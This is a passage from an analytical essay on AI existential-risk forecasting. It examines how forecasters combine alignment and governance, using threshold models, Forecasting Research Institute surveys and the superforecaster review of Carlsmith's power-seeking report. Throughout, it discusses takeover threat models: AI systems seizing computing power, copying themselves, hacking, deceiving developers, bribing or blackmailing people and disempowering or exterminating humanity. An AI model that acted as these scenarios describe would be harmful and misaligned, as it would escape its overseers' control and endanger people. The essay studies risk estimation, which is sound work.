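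However, log-odds are a bad guide for choosing between gambles. Suppose a cautious plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, while a risky plan is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The risky plan is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so anyone maximizing average log-odds would choose the cautious plan.

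### The same effect from two starting points

Suppose each adequate factor lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 2, which divides the odds by about 7.4. The table shows what forecasters would answer from different starting points, where the starting point is the log-odds when neither factor is adequate. A higher starting point means the problem looks harder to the forecaster.

| Starting log-odds | Risk with neither | Risk with one | Risk with both | Interaction contrast |
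|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 73.1% | −18 points |
| +3 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% | −24 points |
| +2 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% | +28 points |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | +3.5 points |

Starting from +3, the first factor lowers the estimated risk by 22 percentage points and the second lowers it by 46, so the forecaster seems to believe that both are needed. Starting from −3, the first lowers it by 4.1 points and the second by only 0.6, so the forecaster seems to believe that either one is enough. The contrast, as a percentage of the two factors' total effect, is +75% from −3 and −35% from +3.

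These two forecasters agree on how alignment and governance combine and disagree only about how hard alignment is, so arguing about whether regulators can do the work of researchers would not settle their disagreement. People do disagree about that difficulty. Lawfare, discussing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, lists it first among three open questions on which the book's case depends.

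Under this model, the contrast is negative if the risk with neither factor and the risk with both add up to more than 100%, and positive if they add up to less. This holds for any starting point, even if one factor has a larger effect than the other. A forecaster who puts the risk below 50% even with neither factor can therefore never appear to believe that both are needed.

This makes the model a poor explanation for a both-needed pattern among moderately concerned forecasters. The median concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended with an overall risk of 20%. If the two factors have equal effects, a negative contrast requires a risk above 50% in every cell except "both adequate". A forecaster at 20% would therefore have to give that one cell a probability of more than 60%. It is possible, but would be unusual, to be that optimistic about both alignment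 and governance and that pessimistic about getting only one of them right. The model predicts that most forecasters at 20% and nearly all skeptics would appear to treat the two as substitutes, and that the both-needed pattern would be common only among people who think catastrophe is very likely. The study did not collect estimates of risk for the four cells, so its data cannot be used to test this prediction.

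Four answers from one person could test the threshold model, because it predicts the fourth from the other three. Hypothetical forecaster A estimated the risk at 45% with neither factor, 10% with alignment alone and 15% with governance alone. Alignment lowers A's log-odds by 2.0 and governance by 1.5, so the model predicts a risk of 2.3% with both, and A said 2%. Forecaster B answered 30%, 27% and 28% for the same three cases, so the model predicts 25% with both, but B said 1%. The model can't explain B's answers from any starting point, so B must think that each factor makes the other more effective.

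A small risk that neither factor can prevent would distort this test, as it distorts ratios. If a skeptic's preventable risk starts at log-odds of −3 and each factor lowers those log-odds by 2, adding a 1% unpreventable risk makes the first factor appear to lower the log-odds of the total risk by 1.3 and the second by only 0.4.

### Why two levels are not enough

A threshold is a claim about what happens between "inadequate" and "adequate", but a four-cell survey doesn't include any levels in between. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that a cliff and a slope that gets very steep look alike from a distance. With only two levels, even a gentle slope can't be distinguished from a cliff, because both can pass through the same two points.

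Adding a "partial" level for each factor gives a three-by-three design. The next table compares two forecasters who both start at log-odds of +3. One believes in the combined-effort model and thinks that a partly adequate factor lowers the log-odds by 1, half as much as an adequate one. The other thinks that each factor has its own critical level, so partial progress leaves the log-odds unchanged. Each cell gives the combined-effort answer first.

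| | Governance inadequate | Governance partial | Governance adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment inadequate** | 95% / 95% | 88% / 95% | 73% / 73% |
| **Alignment partial** | 88% / 95% | 73% / 95% | 50% / 73% |
| **Alignment adequate** | 73% / 73% | 50% / 73% | 27% / 27% |

The two forecasters give identical estimates in the four corner cells, so a survey of only those cells could not distinguish them. Their estimates for the middle cell differ by 22 points. This difference matters for policy because the world may well end up with alignment methods and regulation that are each only partly effective. The combined-effort forecaster thinks this would be as good as solving either problem completely, while the other thinks it would be no better than doing nothing.

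The third level also shows where a forecaster is on the curve. Starting from +3, alignment progress alone lowers the risk from 95% to 88% and then to 73%, so the second step removes about twice as many points as the first. Starting from −3, the first step removes 2.9 points and the second removes 1.1. A larger second step suggests that the forecaster thinks a threshold is still ahead, while a smaller one suggests that they think it has already been passed.

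Nine questions are a lot for forecasters to answer, and they may interpret "partial" very differently. Researchers have published parts of such a grid. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for five levels of political will cover governance in more detail than the three-by-three design would, while Eli Lifland's split of successful worlds starts from the outcomes. Even three levels wouldn't show whether a sharp drop between two of them happens all at once or is spread across the interval.

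### Does safety work have a threshold at all?

There may be no level of effort at which AI becomes safe. *Safety tax functions* raises this objection to its own first model, which draws a single line between safe and unsafe. Some risk always remains, and more investment reduces it further, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the line with contours for different levels of risk. The contours are close together if engineers understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means more redundancy. They are far apart if nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be the case for AI.

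A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a 2025 online discussion of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI with cars. The commenter says that nobody talks about solving car safety once and for all, that engineers make steady progress, and that cars only need to be safe enough.

If each factor removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the contrast should not change sign, because the first factor always removes more risk than the second, however hard the problem looks. For example, if each factor divides the risk by 7.4, a forecaster who starts at 95% would answer 95%, 13% and 1.7%, and the contrast would be +71 points. The sign can change only if there is a region where the problem is so hard that a good deal of work barely lowers the risk. The two-baseline result therefore depends on whether such a region exists, which is possible with a gradual slope as well as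 a cliff.

The car analogy is weaker than it looks on this point. Each crash may have a threshold, but car safety improves smoothly partly because there are millions of crashes of different severity, and a slightly better seat belt saves some people who would have narrowly died without it. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so there is nothing to average over, and the smoothness has to come from the forecaster's uncertainty about the difficulty. Another commenter in the same discussion cites the *Challenger* O-rings as a case where safety engineering was all or nothing.

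Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. Critics of the book argue that if progress is gradual, people can adjust their methods as they go. A commenter on *A non-review* replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the important gap, between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Methods that developers tested before that gap must still work after it.

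Christiano accepts part of this reply. In a passage that the philosopher William MacAskill quotes, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. In the combined-effort model, those experiments make the threshold easier to reach, so Christiano's position implies a lower starting point than Yudkowsky's. Kulveit gives an example of such learning. If abilities grow continuously, some AI systems should try to deceive people but do it badly, and developers who caught them could slow down or stop. A commenter asks what use this would be if a system went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answers that developers with sensible oversight could still halt the training in time, perhaps because a smaller disaster had already frightened them.

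A sharper threshold would bring the answers closer to one of the pure rules. Halving the spread s doubles every log-odds value, so the forecaster who started at +3 would start at +6 and answer 99.8%, 88% and 12%. The contrast would go from −24 to −64 points, even with the difficulty and each factor's contribution unchanged.

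## What did forecasters answer about combined technical and institutional warning signs?

In early 2024, seven superforecasters filled in a spreadsheet that listed every combination of four possible events, such as AI systems killing more than a million people. They estimated how likely each combination was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction if that combination occurred. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the exercise for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and describe it in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It seems to come closer to the four-cell design than any other published survey, but the four events are a poor match for alignment and governance.

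In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the danger from AI. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. A longer survey in 2023 included eleven of these, plus two popular questions from forecasting platforms.

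Eight superforecasters, all of whom had put the risk below 1% and taken part in FRI's adversarial collaboration, answered all thirteen questions. Eleven concerned experts answered three or six questions each. Both groups estimated the risk of extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. This definition excludes the collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of control, so the estimates should be somewhat lower than estimates of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' average was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

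### Sixteen combinations of four events

For the spreadsheet, FRI chose four events that the superforecasters had found especially informative.

| Event | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, or at least 5% of voting-age citizens from a national election |
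| Feasible pathogens, by 2030 | On a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, at least 60% think that someone could create a pathogen that threatens human extinction within 70 years, and at least 30% think it would probably cost less than $5 million |
| AI-caused deaths, by 2050 | AI systems kill more than a million people within a year, no human in charge intended it, and within two years a panel judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% |
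| Power-seeking, by 2050 | Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after it does something like seizing computing power, copying itself or hacking |

Each of the four events can happen or not, which gives sixteen combinations. A forecaster's sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the spreadsheet showed the resulting overall risk. A survey on alignment and governance could use the same format with four rows instead of sixteen. The concerned experts did not take part because FRI considered the task too laborious for anyone but the superforecasters.

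| Combination | Compared with the overall risk | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All four events | 10.7 times | about 10% |
| Pathogens and deaths, with or without the other events | 6.6 times | 6.21% |
| Average over all sixteen combinations | 1 | 0.94% |
| Neither pathogens nor deaths, with or without the other events | about half | about 0.5% |
| None of the four events | 0.3 times | about 0.3% |

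The superforecasters would consider extinction from AI by 2100 roughly 36 times as likely under the worst combination as under the best. Even under the worst combination, they would on average put the probability at about 10%.

The overall risk of 0.94% is nearly four times the average from the previous July. One forecaster went from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five did not change their estimates. The 4.2% estimate alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to the seven-person average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two forecasters may have reacted to events since July or to thinking through the scenarios.

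FRI's method of averaging probably raised the figure too. Given the July average and the two changes, the seven forecasters' own estimates could have averaged at most about 0.8%. But FRI averaged the forecasters' probabilities for each combination, separately averaged their estimates of the risk within it, and then multiplied the two averages. Suppose one forecaster gives a combination a 1% chance and a 40% risk, while another gives it a 49% chance and no risk. The combination adds 0.4 percentage points to the first forecaster's total and nothing to the second's, an average of 0.2. Multiplying the average chance (25%) by the average risk (20%) gives 5 points instead. A survey on alignment and governance should therefore calculate the interaction contrast for each person before averaging.

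Some of the superforecasters' answers were also unstable. They had rated most of the questions twice in 2023, first in about a minute each and two months later in about twenty minutes. Their two ratings of how informative each question was had a correlation of 0.03 for events up to 2030 and 0.99 for later events. Their two estimates of extinction risk if the later events happened had a correlation of 0.92. So there is more reason to trust what the forecasters said about AI-caused deaths and power-seeking than what they said about pathogens and administrative disempowerment.

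### Why the four events do not isolate alignment or governance

Administrative disempowerment can happen without any failure of alignment. For example, it would count if an authoritarian government used an obedient AI system to freeze its opponents' bank accounts. The interviewee who suggested this warning sign also specified that society's response would be inadequate, but the final criteria don't include that.

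Whether pathogens become feasible to make depends mostly on biology and the cost of laboratory work, so it measures neither alignment nor governance. Cheap pathogens would, however, make misuse of an aligned system more dangerous.

The warning sign about AI-caused deaths requires both a technical failure and an institutional one. AI systems must kill people without anyone intending it, and governments must then fail to prevent a repeat. The event would not count if AI never killed anyone, or if it killed a million people and the world responded well. A forecaster's estimate for "no such event" therefore covers two very different situations.

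The power-seeking event counts only if alignment fails and governance partly succeeds, because someone has to notice the behavior and try to stop the system. If the developers ignored the behavior, the event would not count, even though many people would find that more alarming.

Because of this mixing, the spreadsheet can't show whether superforecasters think good governance would make up for failed alignment, though it gives some information about how they combine two dangers in general.

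### Do the pathogens and the deaths reinforce each other?

For two harmful events, a positive interaction contrast means that preventing either one removes much of the danger from the pair.

In their text, McCaslin and colleagues discuss only the two extreme cells, 6.21% with both pathogens and deaths and about half of 0.94% with neither. These numbers still limit the contrast, because the four cells, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.94%. In 2023 the superforecasters had given feasible pathogens a 39% chance and AI-caused deaths a 6% chance. In the spreadsheet they gave a 2.82% chance of both. If the separate chances had not changed, the remaining probabilities are 36.2% for pathogens alone, 3.2% for deaths alone and 57.8% for neither.

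The next table lists three assumed values for the risk with deaths alone and the risk with pathogens alone that each implies. The last column is the risk with both events times the risk with neither, divided by the product of the two single-event risks. A result above 1 means that the two events together multiply the risk by more than the product of their separate effects.

| Risk with deaths alone (assumed) | Risk with pathogens alone (implied) | Contrast in percentage points | Interaction as a ratio |
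|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | +4.9 | 4.4 |
| 3.0% | 1.1% | +2.6 | 0.9 |
| 6.2% | 0.8% | −0.3 | 0.6 |

In percentage points, the contrast is positive unless the risk with deaths alone is nearly as high as the risk with both deaths and pathogens. On the ratio scale, it turns negative once the risk with deaths alone passes about 2.6%. Log-odds give almost the same answer as ratios, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when risks are this small.

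The scenario in the first row is improbable. In an earlier survey, seven superforecasters said on average that AI-caused deaths would multiply their estimate by 23, though one forecaster's strong opinion made this question look more informative than it otherwise would have. The group therefore probably saw the two events as synergistic in percentage points, but on the other scales the interaction could be positive or negative. This estimate is rough because the forecasters may have changed their probabilities by 2024. It suggests they thought preventing either AI disasters or cheap pathogens could remove much of the danger, but it is only weak evidence about how they viewed alignment and governance.

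A prediction market on Manifold separated the technical part of the deaths event from the institutional part. It put the risk of extinction by 2100 after an AI catastrophe at 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% if it is good enough. A good response would therefore remove 62 points of risk after a catastrophe. Someone who accepts these numbers could see the two protections as complements only if good governance removed more than 62 points in a world without such a catastrophe. The risk in that world under bad governance would have to be above 62%, which seems far too high when AI has not yet killed people on that scale.

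However, the market is more useful as an example of how to word the question than as evidence of what forecasters believe. Only two people seem to have traded on it, and their prices are hard to reconcile. The market put the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can't be above 13%. It also put the risk at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they don't, so the overall risk can't be below 13%. These prices are consistent only if the revenue growth is certain and the shutdown is impossible.

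### Unaligned AI, failing institutions and both together

The concerned experts did not fill in the spreadsheet, but three questions put to them in the 2023 survey were roughly about a failure of alignment, a failure of institutions, and a failure of both.

The alignment question was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) by 2070. An AI system would count as aligned AGI if it did very well on hard exam questions and programming problems, passed the best available alignment tests, and made the median safety researcher at least 75% confident that it was not just pretending to be aligned.

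The institutional question was about a general decline by 2050. Any one of several changes would count as a decline, such as a large fall in charitable giving by the richest Americans, a ten-point drop in the corruption score of the United States or the European Union, or a 40% rise in the share of countries that are autocracies.

The joint question covered the three years after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reached $1 trillion. For the answer to be yes, two things would have to happen in that period. Most of an expert panel would have to agree strongly that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress would have to mention AI safety much less often than it mentioned COVID in 2021.

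The table gives the average chance forecasters gave each event and the average relative risk, which is a forecaster's risk estimate if the event happens divided by the same forecaster's overall risk estimate.

| Question | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 34% | 0.8 |
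| Failing institutions by 2050 | 43% | 0.9 | 31% | 1.0 |
| High spending, hard alignment and little political attention by 2070 | 19% | 4.2 | 38% | 1.3 |

Taken at face value, the experts' answers suggest that alignment and governance are substitutes. If most of the danger requires both to fail, success with either would prevent most of it. In the experts' answers, extinction is one and a half times as likely without aligned AGI, about as likely as before if institutions fail, and more than four times as likely if both happen. Multiplying their average forecast of 16.8% by these relative risks gives 25.2%, 15.1% and 70.6%. The stricter test for synergy, which does not add back the risk with neither failure, gives 70.6 − 25.2 − 15.1, or about +30 percentage points.

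The superforecasters' joint answer helps to show whether skeptics have low estimates because they expect humanity to get at least one factor right, or because they doubt that getting both wrong would be fatal. They gave the joint failure a 38% chance, twice the experts' figure, but thought it would multiply the risk by only 1.3. For someone at their average of 0.25%, the risk would rise to about 0.3%. So these skeptics did not depend on humanity avoiding both failures. (A government could still regulate AI well in a period when Congress says little about it, which makes the joint question weaker than "neither factor is adequate".)

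### Why the experts' answers are weak evidence for substitutes

Six experts answered the question about aligned AGI, six the question about institutions and five the joint question. They were mostly different people. FRI showed each expert at most six of the thirteen questions, chosen at random, so any particular expert had at most about a 7% chance of rating all three, and quite possibly nobody did. Differences between the three relative risks may therefore reflect which experts happened to see each question.

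The average relative risk of 4.2 is also unlikely to describe a typical expert. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of an expert's uncertainty about extinction it would resolve. The score is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's old and new forecasts, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved, divided by the greatest value possible for that expert. An expert with an overall risk of 16.8%, a 19% chance of the joint failure and a relative risk of 4.2 would score about 43%. The five experts' scores averaged 10%, so at most one of them can have scored that high.

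A single unusual answer could produce such an average. If one expert's estimate rose from 2% to 30%, a relative risk of 15, and the other four experts each had a relative risk of 1.5, the average would be 4.2. Those four would have given the joint failure a relative risk no higher than the average for having no aligned AGI. Across all six questions about 2050–2070, the middle half of the experts' relative risks fell between 1.0 and 2.0.

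One superforecaster had a similar effect on the figures for administrative disempowerment. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%, a relative risk of 100. The other seven superforecasters' relative risks averaged about 1, so this one answer raised the group's average to 13.4. The group's average risk would have risen only about sixfold, from 0.25% to about 1.5%, if the other seven had kept their estimates the same. Two months earlier, the same person had given a far less extreme answer about this event.

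The joint question also differs from the other two in ways unrelated to combining failures. "No aligned AGI" includes worlds where nobody has built AGI, and FRI suspects that this is why the superforecasters thought the event would lower the risk. The $1 trillion of spending in the joint question makes a world without powerful AI much less likely. If half of the experts' probability for "no aligned AGI" went to worlds without AGI, where the risk from AI was close to zero, an average relative risk of 1.5 would mean 3.0 in the worlds with unaligned AGI. Political neglect would then only have to account for the difference between 3.0 and 4.2, and possibly not all of it, because the joint question also requires the expert panel to agree that alignment is hard.

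Another problem is that none of the institutional question's conditions concerns AI. A country with honest officials and generous billionaires could have no law on AI, and a corrupt autocracy could control its AI companies tightly. So the experts' relative risk of 0.9 doesn't show that they think poor *AI governance* is harmless when alignment succeeds. If they had given AI governance failure a relative risk of about 2.7, the 30 points of synergy in the stricter test would have disappeared. An expert who worries about dictators or terrorists with aligned AI might well give a number that high.

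McCaslin and colleagues caution against adding up separate ratings. They write that without knowing how two conditions relate, it is impossible to tell whether their combined value is "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic". After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference in how informative any two questions were, including the experts' highest- and lowest-scoring questions about the later period.

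For the superforecasters, the same calculation is even less informative. Relative risks of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 all change a starting risk of 0.25% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their ratings of two other questions also suggest that they would learn little from news about either factor. An announcement from OpenAI that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence would resolve 0.28% of their uncertainty about extinction, and a US limit on computing capacity would resolve 0.13%. A question about AI-caused deaths scored 6.3% on the same measure, mainly because of one forecaster.

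### The combinations that experts proposed

In the interviews, the experts chose the warning signs themselves, and several named a technical problem together with a poor response to it. One described AI systems that deceive people and cause deaths or large economic losses, while nobody has good ideas for stopping them and politicians show little interest. Another imagined an AI system with unrestricted internet access running the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange, with no regulations on its alignment. For a later date, the same expert described a world that had not adequately regulated powerful AI systems.

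Ten of the 25 alignment questions from the interviews combined themes, such as alignment and politics. Eight of the ten used "and", and two used "or". An expert who strictly believed that both alignment and governance are needed to avoid catastrophe would have had little reason to add a political failure to an alignment failure, because the alignment failure alone would already bring the full risk. The experts who combined the two with "and" apparently thought that the political response still mattered after the technical work had gone wrong.

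So these experts probably don't think both failures are strictly necessary, but that doesn't mean they think either one is enough. Someone who thinks each failure adds to the risk would also choose "and". The interviewers had asked for events that would change the estimate a lot, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that people often use "and" to combine several weak signals into a strong one.

When FRI turned these ideas into forecasting questions, it often dropped the institutional part. For the deceptive systems, it asked whether AI would cause a disaster with at least 200 deaths or $2 billion in damage, and then another at least two years later. A second disaster might indicate political neglect, but it could also happen despite a serious response. FRI never finished a question for the scenario about inadequate regulation. The expert who proposed the joint question wanted it to require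 a competitive world, with more than a fifth of computing power outside the United States and Europe, but the final criteria don't mention this.

### When a warning sign makes people act

An AI disaster can raise a forecast of catastrophe because it is evidence that the technology is dangerous, but it can also lower the forecast because it may frighten governments into controlling the technology. Will Aldred, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after administrative disempowerment as without it. Aldred thought such a warning might make leaders and the public take the risk much more seriously, and could even reduce the risk overall.

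The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It also suggested that experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response, or might think it especially hard to recover from. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, a similar group of concerned participants would have *lowered* their estimates if a series of escalating disasters had killed many people or done great damage, largely for the reason Aldred gave.

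The two results are compatible if the effect of a technical failure depends on how institutions react to it. If a question describes only the failure, each forecaster has to guess the reaction, and a forecaster who expects a strong response may treat the failure as good news. A four-cell survey would have to specify both the failure and the reaction.

Even with detailed criteria, people may disagree about whether a warning sign has occurred. Suppose AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's computers. This would clearly resemble the behavior in FRI's power-seeking question, which lists hacking and attempts to get around developers' restrictions.

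The break-in might still not count as the event. The behavior must be autonomous, and a judge would have to decide how autonomous the agents were, given that their task already involved hacking. The developers must also try to disable or destroy the system itself, so ending an evaluation or tightening its security might not be enough.

In 2023 the superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance of happening by 2050, and the experts gave it 54%. A Manifold market with very few traders put a slightly edited version of the question at 66%. The superforecasters expected the event to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.4 on average, and the experts expected a factor of 1.4.

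## Why do skeptics expect little risk even if alignment fails?

In 2023 a panel of superforecasters rated alignment as harder than Joe Carlsmith did, but put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, a fifth of his figure. Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He calculated his figure by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

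Open Philanthropy hired the forecasting company Good Judgment, under a $231,000 contract, to have superforecasters review the report and make their own estimates. Some of the reviewers were also AI experts. They first worked alone, then moved to a platform where they and other superforecasters could question one another. They gave their final answers in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compares the panel's medians with the report's estimates. The last column below shows Carlsmith's product with only that row's figure replaced by the superforecasters' median.

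| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product with this figure replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** people can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| **Incentives:** there are strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
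| **High-impact failures:** deployed systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| **Disempowerment:** they permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| **Catastrophe:** this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |
| **Product of the figures above** | 5.1% | 0.2% | |
| **Overall estimate as stated** | 5% | 1% | |

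If Carlsmith adopted only the superforecasters' view of alignment, the product of his probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.4%. If he adopted only their last three figures, it would fall to 0.1%. The superforecasters are less worried because of what they expect to happen after people have built such systems and found them hard to align. They differ most from Carlsmith on disempowerment, and adopting their figure for that alone would divide his product by eight.

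The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their stated overall estimate was 1%. A product of medians can be far from the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. One answers 5% and 80%, another 80% and 5%, and the third 5% for both. The median for each premise is 5%, so the medians multiply to 0.25%, but the median of the three people's products is 4%.

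The superforecasters still look much less worried than Carlsmith if the 1% figure is right. They gave the first three premises a joint probability of about 42%, so an overall risk of 1% means a risk of about 2.4% once those premises hold, compared with 25% for Carlsmith.

Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters concerns values. Carlsmith regards the final premise, that permanent rule by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives the probability of disempowerment, which is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

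### What happens after a trillion-dollar failure

A superforecaster can agree that alignment is difficult and still expect companies to manage it, or to hold back the systems they can't make safe. Either expectation would lower the figure for high-impact failures, so the 58% is not an estimate of how likely alignment is to be inadequate.

The next step is more informative because alignment has clearly failed in practice once AI systems have seized power and done $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives only a 2% risk of existential catastrophe from that point (5% times 40%), compared with Carlsmith's 38%.

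The survey did not specify whether governance was adequate in this situation, so the 2% is an average over worlds with good and bad institutions. Two forecasters could reach it for very different reasons. One thinks that governments and companies would regain control 95% of the time, and that the risk would be 40% if they did not. In this view, governance can substitute for alignment, as under the either-suffices rule. The other thinks the risk would be 2% however institutions behaved, because AI systems would rarely be able or inclined to take over the world. This forecaster gives a low risk in all four cells, so we can learn almost nothing from those answers about how the two factors combine.

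Forecasters' written reasons might help distinguish these two forecasters, though we should interpret them with some caution. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews and was not much moved by the arguments, but he points out that good forecasters' advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration produced many more such reasons, from a different group whom the institute had chosen partly for their low estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the participants under aliases, which begin with letters from A to K for skeptics and from P to Z for concerned participants. The discussions took place just after GPT-4's release, so they reflect what people knew about AI in the spring of 2023.

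### A long chain of steps

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned participants was that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out. Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two sides reason differently. In Teshi's account, skeptics use a "default-success" style, listing the events that extinction requires and multiplying their probabilities, which gives a low probability of extinction. Concerned participants instead multiply the probabilities of the events that *survival* requires, which gives a low probability of survival.

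The skeptics' chain resembles the rule that either alignment or governance is enough to prevent catastrophe, because breaking any one link in it prevents extinction, while the concerned group's chain resembles the rule that both are needed.

But skeptics argue that a catastrophe requires many conditions besides failures of alignment and governance. An AI system must also pursue a goal that leads to human deaths, have the physical means to cause them, and succeed before 2100. If these conditions are unlikely enough, the risk stays low even when alignment and governance have both failed.

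Forecasters who estimate a chain of events step by step may underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened. For example, a forecaster asked about disempowerment may picture today's world plus one bad accident, when the question describes a world full of capable, misaligned systems that have already done enormous damage. This is a known weakness of the method, and Good Judgment's survey included a question about it.

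### Slow change

Skeptics expect AI progress to continue. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median skeptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

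The skeptics expected the delay partly because some important tasks may keep needing people for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars, and because machines may be slower to master physical work than thinking. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision.

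Kim, a skeptic, argued that many technologies help improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Xander replied that the number of people who can invent things has been the main limit on growth, and that data centers could add digital minds much faster than families can raise children. Dean, another skeptic, answered that data centers take years to build. Quentin, on the concerned side, doubted that AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

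If the skeptics are right about the pace of AI progress, the risk by 2100 is low whether or not alignment and governance succeed, because a catastrophe would probably come later. Blake, a skeptic, compared the question to predicting that a speeding car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake wouldn't be surprised if the car crashed, but would be surprised if it crashed in that stretch. Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.2%, but had put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4% on another platform. Good Judgment's panel showed a similar pattern, giving a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, assuming that such AI exists by 2070.

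Slow change gives people more time to notice and fix problems, so it also supports the idea that governance can substitute for alignment. A survey that asked about all four cells up to 2200 or later would make it easier to tell whether skeptics expect little risk because the forecast period ends too soon for a catastrophe or because they trust institutions to prevent one.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

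Skeptics distinguished sharply between killing most people and killing everyone. Ike thought an all-out nuclear war would very probably kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada accessible only by air or sea. Ike pointed out that about three quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas, so if they alone survived, more than 7 million people would remain.

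These examples support the skeptics less than they seem to, because the study also counted a permanent economic collapse as an existential catastrophe. Wesley, a concerned participant, noted that a world where only hunter-gatherers in Papua New Guinea survived could meet that definition, since their economy would be far below $1 trillion a year. Blake replied that they would have to stay that poor for a million years. The skeptics' argument therefore requires people to survive and rebuild, which is plausible if the AI systems are gone but much less plausible if they are still in charge.

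The concerned participants doubted that killing everyone would stay difficult. Riley thought a very advanced civilization could do it with the equivalent of a small laboratory. Pascal imagined a slower route, in which AI becomes popular over years of rapid growth and shapes a world where hardly anyone lives beyond its reach.

Pascal also asked whether skeptics would change their minds if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, who had argued that an AI would gain more from exploiting people than from killing them, said this would sway them. Pascal suggested that if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, to about 66 times its starting level, extermination would probably still take more than 0.1% of an AI's resources. At 30% a year, output would grow about 2,600-fold, and Pascal thought the share needed could well fall below 0.1%.

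Kim saw a tension in the concerned view, because an AI weak enough to have reason to fear humanity may fail to destroy it, while one strong enough to succeed has little to fear. The concerned replied that an AI might kill people without fearing them, by using up the land, energy and materials they depend on.

The study also asked participants how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, or 32 times as high. On existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. Disagreement about survivors in remote villages and economic recovery may therefore explain a good part of that larger gap, but skeptics also think AI is very unlikely to kill even most people this century.

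### Would society step in?

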